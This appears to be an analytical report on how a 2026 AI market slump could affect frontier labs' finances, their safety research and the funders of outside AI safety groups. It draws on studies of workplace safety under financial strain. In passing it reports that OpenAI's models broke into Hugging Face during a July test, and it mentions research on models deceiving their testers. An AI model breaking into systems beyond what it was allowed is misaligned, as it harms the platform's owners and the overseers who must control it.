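A lab would usually try to renegotiate with its suppliers before it ran out of money. Suppose it owes a cloud company $10 billion a year, and the cloud company could get only $6 billion from another tenant. The cloud company would do better to accept $7 billion than to let the lab fail. In a general AI slump, another tenant might pay only $3 billion, so the lab could ask for a lower price. If the cloud company borrowed to build the data centre, its lenders would also have to agree.

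Microsoft would have strong reasons to negotiate with OpenAI. Zitron estimates that OpenAI accounted for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter, or $10 billion. That is as much as OpenAI earned from its own customers in the same three months.

Guarantors would join the negotiations too. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic couldn't pay the rent, Broadcom might rather help Anthropic than repay the lenders.

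A lab can also sell itself. The most likely buyers are large technology companies that already own chips and have customers for the models, although competition regulators might object. Anthropic's co-founders could block a sale with their special share. The foundation that controls OpenAI would take part in any decision to sell it.

A buyer may want only the researchers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a lab that had raised $1.3 billion the year before. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's technology. Inflection continued as a company, but its former researchers built models for Microsoft.

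A merger with a company that has other income, such as xAI's with SpaceX earlier in 2026, is a milder version of the same thing. Two loss-making labs would gain less from merging, because they would also combine their computing bills.

Governments may not want a leading lab to fail or pass into foreign hands. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that all but a handful of states can build only part of what they need. A government could support a lab with contracts, loans or guarantees, or by buying shares. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, a sum that would last OpenAI less than three months.

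Government help would probably come with conditions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models everywhere. A government that had put money into a lab would have even more influence over its customers and releases.

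Complete closure is the least likely outcome for a lab with billions of dollars in sales. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court decides which contracts it can drop, and the lab should be able to sell a model that earns more than it costs to run. A small lab with an outdated model and no customers might close. Whoever handled its bankruptcy would still have to keep the model's files secure.

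### Would a slump slow frontier AI?

Pejic thinks that access to capital determines which labs stay at the frontier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were "just a single bear market away from falling behind" before Anthropic's IPO. Zitron goes further and doubts that the two labs can keep the promises that cloud companies have based their own spending on.

The stress tests support Pejic's argument for OpenAI, which could run short of cash within about a year if sales disappoint and investors stay away. They support it less for Anthropic, which has enough cash to last years and would be profitable if stock pay and donations were excluded. However, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

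Zitron's warning bears more on who would lose money than on how fast models would improve. If OpenAI stopped paying for a data centre, the owner would lose money, but another lab could rent the chips for less. Developers might not build the next one, however, so the effect on computing power would appear a year or two later.

Those who expect progress to continue can point to the hyperscalers' profits. Pejic names Google as one of the two likely winners because it makes its own chips, owns its cloud and can reach customers through its other products. OpenAI could therefore fall behind without the frontier as a whole slowing much. Zitron's own figures put Google's commitments for technical infrastructure at about $802 billion, with $213.4 billion due within a year, so Google is already committed to adding more computing power in 2027, regardless of its share price.

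The hyperscalers could still become more cautious. At the end of October, several large technology companies reported capital spending or forecasts below analysts' estimates, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*. Their spending may still be rising, so this is only a weak sign of a slowdown. Spending cuts at Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be much stronger evidence than another small funding round at OpenAI.

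The two sides also differ on how much money a better model requires. Pejic writes that cash "often translates linearly to model quality". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some evidence against this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods.

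A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million on chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second in practice and rent for $2 an hour. That is roughly 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter costs, excluding stock pay and donations. A lab could lose most of its funding and still afford a run of that size.

But researchers find better methods by running many experiments, most of which never lead to a product. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab that kept its final training run but cancelled the experiments might release its next model on time and have few new methods to use in the one after that.

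According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Suppose a lab's spending triples each year while better methods make each dollar four times as effective, so that its effective computing power grows twelvefold. If a slump kept spending flat but methods improved at the same rate, growth would fall to fourfold a year, and the lab would need about 21 months to make the progress it used to make in 12. If running fewer experiments also halved the yearly improvement in methods, from fourfold to twofold, the same progress would take about three and a half years.

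Less well-funded labs also provide some evidence. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab much smaller than the leading American ones, released Kimi K3, a model that others can download and run. British and American government testers gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A lab with less money can evidently follow the frontier at a distance. But it can learn from methods that richer labs have discovered, so its progress doesn't show how fast the frontier would move if those labs cut their research.

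On this evidence, a slump confined to AI shares and private funding would probably slow OpenAI first and have much less effect on Google or Anthropic over the next year or two. A general recession that also reduced hyperscalers' profits and customers' spending could slow all three.

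## Checking whether a lab protects its safety research when money is short

A lab can survive a slump but become less safe if it cuts safety research. After paying lenders and suppliers, its managers decide what else to cut, and safety research is tempting because it brings in little revenue of its own. Most of its benefits also arrive late, so investors value them even less when they require a higher return. The cut is also hard to see from outside. Customers notice within minutes when a chatbot slows down, but they can't tell whether the lab has halved its tests for deceptive behaviour.

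Managers also have reasons to keep safety research. If a model leaks data or breaks into someone's computers, the lab can lose customers and face lawsuits, and insurers may refuse to cover the next failure. Regulators can also fine the lab, though maximum fines differ widely. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, equal to about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, or about $1.2 billion for OpenAI at its third-quarter rate.

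Some safety research also improves a lab's products. In 2022 OpenAI trained models on people's ratings of their answers, a method that safety researchers had helped to develop. People preferred one such model's answers to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had not been trained this way. A lab has a strong commercial reason to keep funding work like that. Research into whether some future model might deceive its testers does much less for this year's sales, so it is more likely to be cut.

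### What happened in factories, airlines and mines

Frontier labs are too few for a statistical study of how they treat safety when money is short, but economists have studied accidents in other industries. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used government injury records from 2002 to 2009 for workplaces belonging to 2,251 American companies. When a company had 22 cents more debt per dollar of assets, a typical difference, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, or about two more per 1,000 workers.

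Badly run companies might have both more debt and more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. A 2004 tax break let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies that happened to have large debts falling due. Swings in oil prices changed how much money oil producers could spend on their other businesses. In each case they compared affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere.

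Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at heavily indebted companies. The estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow would lower a company's injury rate by 8% to 12%. The oil test included only 19 oil producers, but the three tests affected largely different companies, so one hidden cause is unlikely to explain all the results.

Pressure from lenders and shareholders may have similar effects. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say over the business. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes a study by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel in which companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers close to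 meeting a forecast may have skimped on safety to reach it.

Airline data cover rarer and more serious accidents. Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 in *Profitability and Product Quality*. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The main estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time.

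The effect seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. Regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or those airlines may have raised money more easily. Both explanations suggest that a small, struggling lab deserves more scrutiny than its size would imply.

Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that airlines in financial distress lost more baggage, ran late more often and cut their prices more aggressively. Service improved again once they entered bankruptcy and could stop paying many old debts. Lost baggage is a poor proxy for crashes, but the pattern suggests that safety may suffer most while a company is still struggling to pay its bills, before any bankruptcy.

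A study of American metal mines separates two effects that are hard to tell apart in the other studies. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, start with a company that chooses its output, *q*, and its safety equipment, *E*, to make this sum as large as possible:

*p* × *q* − *κ* × *A* − *R* × *E*

Here *p* is the price of the metal, *A* is the number of accidents, *κ* is what each accident costs the company, and *R* is the cost of financing a unit of safety equipment. Higher output causes more accidents and leaves less time for safety training. A lower price gives the company less reason to rush, which makes the mine safer. But it also weakens the company's finances, so *R* rises and the company buys less safety equipment, which makes the mine more dangerous.

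The first effect was larger. Using three decades of prices for 16 metals, Charles and colleagues found that a 1% price rise led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13% more safety violations found by government inspectors. A 20% fall in price would therefore reduce injuries by about 3%.

To isolate the effect of cash, they looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. When the price of copper rises, for example, a company with a copper mine and a zinc mine has more money to spend on both, but its zinc miners have no new reason to hurry. Injuries fell at mines like the zinc mine, so extra cash improved safety when it came without extra pressure to produce.

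### Where the comparison with AI fails

A clean accident record is much weaker evidence about a frontier lab's safety than about a factory's. Injuries in factories and mines are common enough for researchers to count every year, but a lab could cut its safety research and go years without a serious accident before having a catastrophic one.

Factory managers also know which precautions work. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. AI safety researchers are still trying to find out which precautions work, so cancelling one of their projects might do no harm, or it might delay a method that every lab needs.

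In AI, more of the harm could fall on people with no connection to the company. Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion and an accident would do $1 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose only what the lab is worth, so reducing the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to them and $10 billion to society. A safety programme that achieved this for $3 billion would be well worth it for society but a bad investment for shareholders, which means that *κ* in the mining formula is too low.

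Layoffs of safety researchers are less likely because they would save relatively little money. If 100 safety researchers cost $2 million each per year, dismissing them all would save $200 million a year, less than 0.2% of what OpenAI plans to spend in 2027. The chips they use and the releases they delay can cost much more, so managers who want to save money may keep the safety team but give it fewer chips and less time.

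### Safety teams lost out in good years too

During the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, several technology companies cut teams that worked on responsible AI. Meta broke up its responsible innovation team in September 2022, two months before it announced 11,000 job cuts. Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs in early 2023 when it closed its ethics and society team, which had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven. It kept a separate office of responsible AI.

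Twitter had the clearest financial motive. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 partly with about $13 billion of loans that Twitter had to repay. A week later it laid off about half its staff, including all but one of the 17 people on its AI ethics team. We would expect such cuts at a company with heavy debts from Cohn and Wardlaw's results, but Musk also disagreed with much of what Twitter's previous managers had done.

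Meta and Microsoft could easily have afforded their teams, and Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI at the time. Their cuts are better evidence of managers' priorities than of what happens when a company runs short of cash. The teams also worked mostly on problems such as bias and harmful product design, rather than on the loss of control over powerful models.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that week. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it the promised amount.

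OpenAI wasn't short of investors. A few months earlier, employees had sold shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and in October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Its chips were scarce because they had become useful for building and running products. A mining company makes a similar choice when it neglects training while metal prices are high.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a lab's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's total will be about 2% of the total in two years.

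### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had slowed the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. The company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and early evidence indicated that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

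According to *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

OpenAI's August pause is evidence that a lab under financial pressure can still slow down. Its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, which disappointed some investors (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*).

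The pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a large loss for the sake of safety. Sam Altman said the pause would affect later releases but that new models were still coming soon, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by then the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A lab in that position may be able to use the chips from a paused training run to serve paying customers. 刘 also quotes online critics who suspected that labs could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders have little means of telling whether a lab paused a run for safety or for another reason.

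Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

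Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These people came from the teams that build its models, so moving them probably cost more than hiring the same number of new staff would have.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, which suggests that a newly listed lab can announce a delay without its share price immediately collapsing. The rise doesn't prove investors liked the delay, because buyers may have been responding to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some encryption.

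Anthropic was under pressure over safety as well as money. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Anthropic may have delayed the model partly to keep its remaining researchers.

Anthropic had enough cash to last for years and OpenAI had much less, so the pauses show that a lab can briefly delay a release without plentiful cash. But neither lab was close to running out, so the pauses don't show what managers would do if a delay meant missing a payment to a supplier.

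### Does a slump slow the race or speed up releases?

Some people hope that a slump would give safety researchers time to catch up, because labs would train fewer large models. Others fear that labs would release models sooner because they needed the revenue. The mining study suggests that either could be right, depending on the kind of slump.

If customers lose interest in AI, a lab gains less by releasing a model early. If investors leave while customers keep buying, an early release is as profitable as before and the lab needs the money more. Most of the autumn 2026 sell-off looked like the second case, because AI companies' sales were still growing when their shares fell, but OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November makes that less certain.

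Delays are more dangerous for a lab that is short of cash. If a three-month delay costs $1.5 billion in sales, a lab with $24 billion loses 6% of its cash, while a lab with $6 billion loses 25%. Investors can add to the pressure by tying payments to a launch or a technical milestone, as Amazon did with OpenAI. Airlines in financial distress have also cut prices, which fits the idea that companies in trouble chase quick revenue.

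The mining comparison doesn't hold for competition, because a lab may win customers by releasing first, while no single mine can win the world copper market by digging faster. A slump slows the race to release first only if most of the leading labs slow down. If Google can keep spending while OpenAI can't, OpenAI may feel it has to release sooner to keep up.

A slump is therefore more likely to help if it reduces customer demand and every large lab's training budget at the same time. Even then, fewer large training runs would give safety researchers more time only if they still had salaries and computing power. If a slump mainly affects investors, the fear of rushed releases is better supported.

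### What outsiders can check

An outsider needs more than one figure to tell whether a lab is protecting its safety research. Changes over time are more useful than one year's total, so the outsider needs to start collecting figures before money gets tight.

| What to check | Warning sign | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers as a share of technical staff | The share falls for two reports in a row | The lab relabels product staff as safety staff |
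| Safety research's share of computing power | The lab promises a percentage but won't say of what | The lab counts routine monitoring as research |
| Time for testing before release | Testers get less time with more capable models | Automated tests can be faster without being worse |
| Departures | Several senior safety researchers leave within months | New wealth after a listing, or contracts that forbid criticism |
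| Outside evaluators' access | The lab gives access later or blocks publication | Evaluators see an older or weaker model |
| Filings and loan terms | New debt, or payments that depend on a launch | Accounts rarely show safety spending separately |

Cuts to safety staff need to be compared with cuts in the rest of the lab. Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical staff, including 100 safety researchers, and dismisses 200 people. If 10 of them are safety researchers, the safety share of technical staff stays at 5%, but if 30 are, it falls to 3.9%. Managers might describe either cut as part of a 10% reduction across the company.

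A lab can easily inflate the share of computing power it reports for safety by counting monitoring along with research. OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to Deutscher. At that rate, a lab with 100,000 chips that monitors work running on 30,000 of them needs another 6,000 for monitoring. If safety research uses 4,000, the lab can say that it devotes 10% of its chips to safety. If it then halves the research, it can still say 8%. Monitoring is valuable, but it is part of using today's models and doesn't replace research on later ones.

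Testing time can shrink even when a lab has plenty of money. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In April 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days. It helps an outsider to know when testers first received the version customers would use, because months spent testing an earlier version may miss faults in the final one.

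Departures are most informative when people explain them. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares under the company's exit agreements if they refused to promise not to criticise it, so their silence was weak evidence that they had no complaints. Where people go also matters, because a researcher who moves to another lab's safety team may still do the same work.

For outside evaluators, the important details are which model they can test, how early they can start, and whether the lab can stop them from publishing. Amodei has called for laws requiring independent testing and evaluators with access similar to employees'. A legal requirement would be harder for a lab to drop in a bad year than a voluntary arrangement.

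The loan terms in a company's filings are worth checking. They often require the borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash or limit its debts. A lab close to one of those limits needs closer watching, because workplace safety worsened at companies after they broke such terms.

A lab's written safety rules provide another test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that a lab should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, as an "aspirational north star". Outsiders can ask whether the structured safety documents existed before each run and who could reject them. If a lab pauses training, they can also ask what must change before it resumes and check whether the lab relaxes those conditions when money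 runs short.

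## Judging how exposed outside safety funding is

Safety researchers outside the labs can lose funding when AI share prices fall, because some of their donors made their money in technology, although these researchers don't lose their jobs when a lab's managers cut a budget.

### Who pays for the outside groups

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a detailed public list of these donors. Manifund, which runs a website where people fund projects publicly, last updated the bulletin on 1 November.

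| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors | $60 million | $200 million | A target it has since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss charity | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit covering all its causes |
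| Astralis Foundation, which pools donors' money | Unknown | $100 million | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Its published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons, a joint grant round | None | $45 million | Its own forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Private communication with Manifund |
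| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | $53 million | Mostly estimates |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its 2026 share could be higher, because several of the other figures are targets. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, hadn't published a list of its AI grants by November.

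Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and is one of the five smaller funders. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to change the overall picture.

A bigger complication is that funders often promise money years before they pay it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. But its commitment of at least $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical research group, covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Part of this year's total will therefore pay salaries in 2027 and later, which should soften the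 first year of a slump.

Public records can also mislead. Coefficient's database listed $240.6 million of grants from its main AI fund for 2026 so far, against $324.3 million for all of 2025. Anyone relying on it might have concluded that giving was shrinking in a year when it roughly tripled.

Government programmes are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has just over £27 million for research grants, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so some of this money also depends on the AI industry. In the United States, the AI Forge programme offers university teams about $1.5 million each for one year. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, but they can't use it to pay salaries.

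### What the donors own

Most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through a foundation called Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* describes it as having no staff and working closely with Coefficient. Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, around a fifth of its giving across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

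Several of the other funders are connected to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind SFF, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Moskovitz also took part, as did the charity now called Macroscopic and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, whose foundation is one of the smaller funders. Little is public about how much of these stakes they still hold. Moskovitz and Tuna moved theirs into a nonprofit last year, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

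Tallinn's giving has also depended on the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For several years Tallinn promised to give at least the value of 20,000 ether at its lowest price of the year. This minimum was about $24 million in 2023 and $42 million in 2024, and Tallinn gave more in both years. A donor can keep such a promise even after a crash, but recipients can then count on much less.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $325 billion at the autumn valuation, so $250 million of grants is less than 0.1% of the foundation's wealth. OpenAI could lose half its value without forcing the foundation to give less. But the foundation might still struggle to sell its shares, because the most likely buyers are the same investors who were hesitating over OpenAI's funding round.

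A fall in AI shares can hurt the labs and these donors at the same time. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that the budget for checking AI companies could shrink just when they need more checking. Owning shares in a larger technology company may not protect donors much. Meta and Microsoft had held up in earlier AI sell-offs, but both were falling on 20 November, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026).

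Having many funders doesn't necessarily protect a research group, because the funders may get their money from the same place. The research group FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025 and expected its mix of funders to help it through changes in the funding environment, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Three of the five main supporters it named were Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, whose principal donors had all invested in Anthropic. The fourth, a research centre at Georgetown University, started with $55 million from Coefficient, which then had a different name. The fifth was a fund set up by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association. FAR.AI is still safer than a group with one funder, since five organisations are unlikely to turn it down for the same reason, but a fall in technology shares could hurt nearly all of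 them at once.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Manifund's table omits the largest potential source of money, which is the pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their shares in the company, or roughly 1.34 billion shares.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Staff have promised about $23 billion of stock, and the company contributes up to three shares for each one they give. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate of $53 billion for the company's contribution at $95 a share.

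| Share price in 2026 | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| About $59 (May funding round) | $79 billion | $50 billion |
| $83 (offer price, 18 November) | $112 billion | $70 billion |
| $78 (opening price, 25 November) | $105 billion | $66 billion |
| $112.71 (2 December) | $151 billion | $95 billion |

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic rises 6.1% after-hours as AI sector rallies* (2026) reports the November low, and its *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) reports the December price. In the week between those two prices, the founders' pledge gained about $47 billion, around 25 times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give this year.

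Safety groups can't spend any of this yet. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money or when. They may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all their shares. Many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs before the spring. Some staff donations will go into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable.

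Much of the money will probably go to other causes, such as global health, but a small share of it could greatly expand safety research, even after a crash. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff had about $370 billion for charity between them. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion. If their shares lost half their value and they gave away only 5% a year, they would still give more than $9 billion. A tenth of that smaller sum would equal about half of what existing AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

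### What happened when FTX collapsed

The field has already lost one large donor suddenly. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund, a charitable programme. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

In November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX couldn't repay them because it had secretly lent much of the money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

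The New York Times tallied more than $530 million that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put into over 70 AI-related companies, research groups and individuals. But $500 million of this bought shares in Anthropic, leaving about $30 million for the rest. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million and the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million. The Future Fund also cancelled an essay competition about the future of AI with prizes of up to $1.5 million.

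Some groups then had to repay money they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators reclaim many of the gifts it made while insolvent in the previous two years. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its grant without waiting for a claim. Effective Ventures, an umbrella organisation for several charities, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's administrators also sought about $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, and went to court for information about the $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

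Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding, but it also paused most new commitments in this area and raised its standards for grants. There are no consistent yearly totals to show when the field's funding recovered, but in 2024 Coefficient committed more to AI safety alone than the Future Fund had committed to all its causes. By that measure, the field replaced the lost money in about two years. Groups that had hired staff counting on a promised grant needed the money much sooner, and some were still dealing with repayment claims in 2024.

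An ordinary market fall in the same year had much milder effects. Meta's shares lost about three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Citing the fall in its donors' assets, Open Philanthropy cut its planned 2022 giving from $500 million to $350 million for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help poor people. The charities kept the money they had already received. That 30% cut is a better guide than FTX to how a slump in AI shares would affect funding.

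Donations from Anthropic's staff should be much safer from repayment claims than FTX's were. Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, expects charities to keep these gifts even if the whole industry collapses, because employees earned their shares legitimately. But if a donor has borrowed heavily against shares and goes bankrupt, creditors can sometimes reclaim recent gifts, even if the donor did nothing dishonest.

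### Do donors give less when markets fall?

Economists have studied this question for university endowments, which are investments that pay for teaching and research. An endowment usually has a payout rule, such as spending 5% of its average value over the past three years. If it is worth $100 million for two years and then falls to $70 million, the average is $90 million and the payout drops from $5 million to $4.5 million. A 30% fall in the investments therefore reduces spending by only 10% in the first year.

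In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2014), Jeffrey Brown, Stephen Dimmock, Jun-Koo Kang and Scott Weisbenner found that after losses, American research universities often paid out less than their own rules called for, but they didn't pay out correspondingly more after gains. The pattern was strongest when an endowment was worth about as much as when the university's president took office, which suggests presidents didn't want to leave behind less than they had inherited. Universities also cut staff after their endowments lost money.

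Ordinary donors appear to be more reliable. John List and Yana Peysakhovich compared American charitable giving with the stock market in *Charitable donations are more responsive to stock market booms than busts* (2011) and found that donations rose more in good years for the market than they fell in bad ones.

Neither study describes AI safety donors very well. List and Peysakhovich's totals combine the decisions of millions of households, many of which give from their wages. But a few dozen wealthy people pay for most outside safety research, so one person's decision can change the total. Universities want their endowments to last forever, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give away nearly all their money in their lifetimes. Coefficient also argues that safety groups can do more with money now than with money in two years. A donor who believes that has good reason to keep giving after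 a loss, even if the fortune runs out sooner.

### Testing a warning from 2024

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares could hurt safety research. Option prices at the time implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia would lose more than half its value within a year. If that happened, Todd expected other speculative investments to fall too, and some donors might lose half their wealth. He thought funding would then become tighter, though probably less so than in 2023, after FTX collapsed. He also worried that the public would come to see people who warned about AI as alarmists.

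Others expect funding to hold up because donors already have more money than they can give away well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance but lack people to assess the projects. Suppose a donor wants to give $3 billion a year but has staff to assess only $1 billion of grants. If the donor's wealth halved, the budget might fall to $1.5 billion, which would still cover all the grants the staff could assess.

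The market part of Todd's warning nearly came true this autumn. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Technology shares partly recovered on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive.

Safety grants show no sign of a similar fall. Lightcone Commons had planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, but by 1 November it expected to distribute about $45 million. BlueDot made $1.18 million of grants in the 17 days to 1 November, more than twice its average daily rate for the year, although it had taken over a grant programme from Coefficient in September. SFF's recommended total fell by about $1.4 million in early October, but SFF had withdrawn at least one grant because of the recipient's public statements, so the drop is little evidence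 of a shortage of money.

These grants are a weak test of Todd's warning. The figures stop on 1 November, before the worst weeks of the sell-off. Donors had also promised much of the money earlier, as venture investors had before the 1987 crash. Donors with Anthropic shares may not feel poorer, since the price in early December was almost double the May price. Grants committed in the first half of 2027 will be much better evidence, especially renewals for existing groups.

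Even if Todd is right, funding could stay high by past standards. If Coefficient's AI commitments fell from $1 billion to $500 million, they would still be 42% above the 2025 level and about three times the 2024 level. But research groups have grown to match the new budgets. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50. After such a cut, a group that doubled its staff in 2026 could be unable to pay them, even though the field would have more money than it did in 2024.

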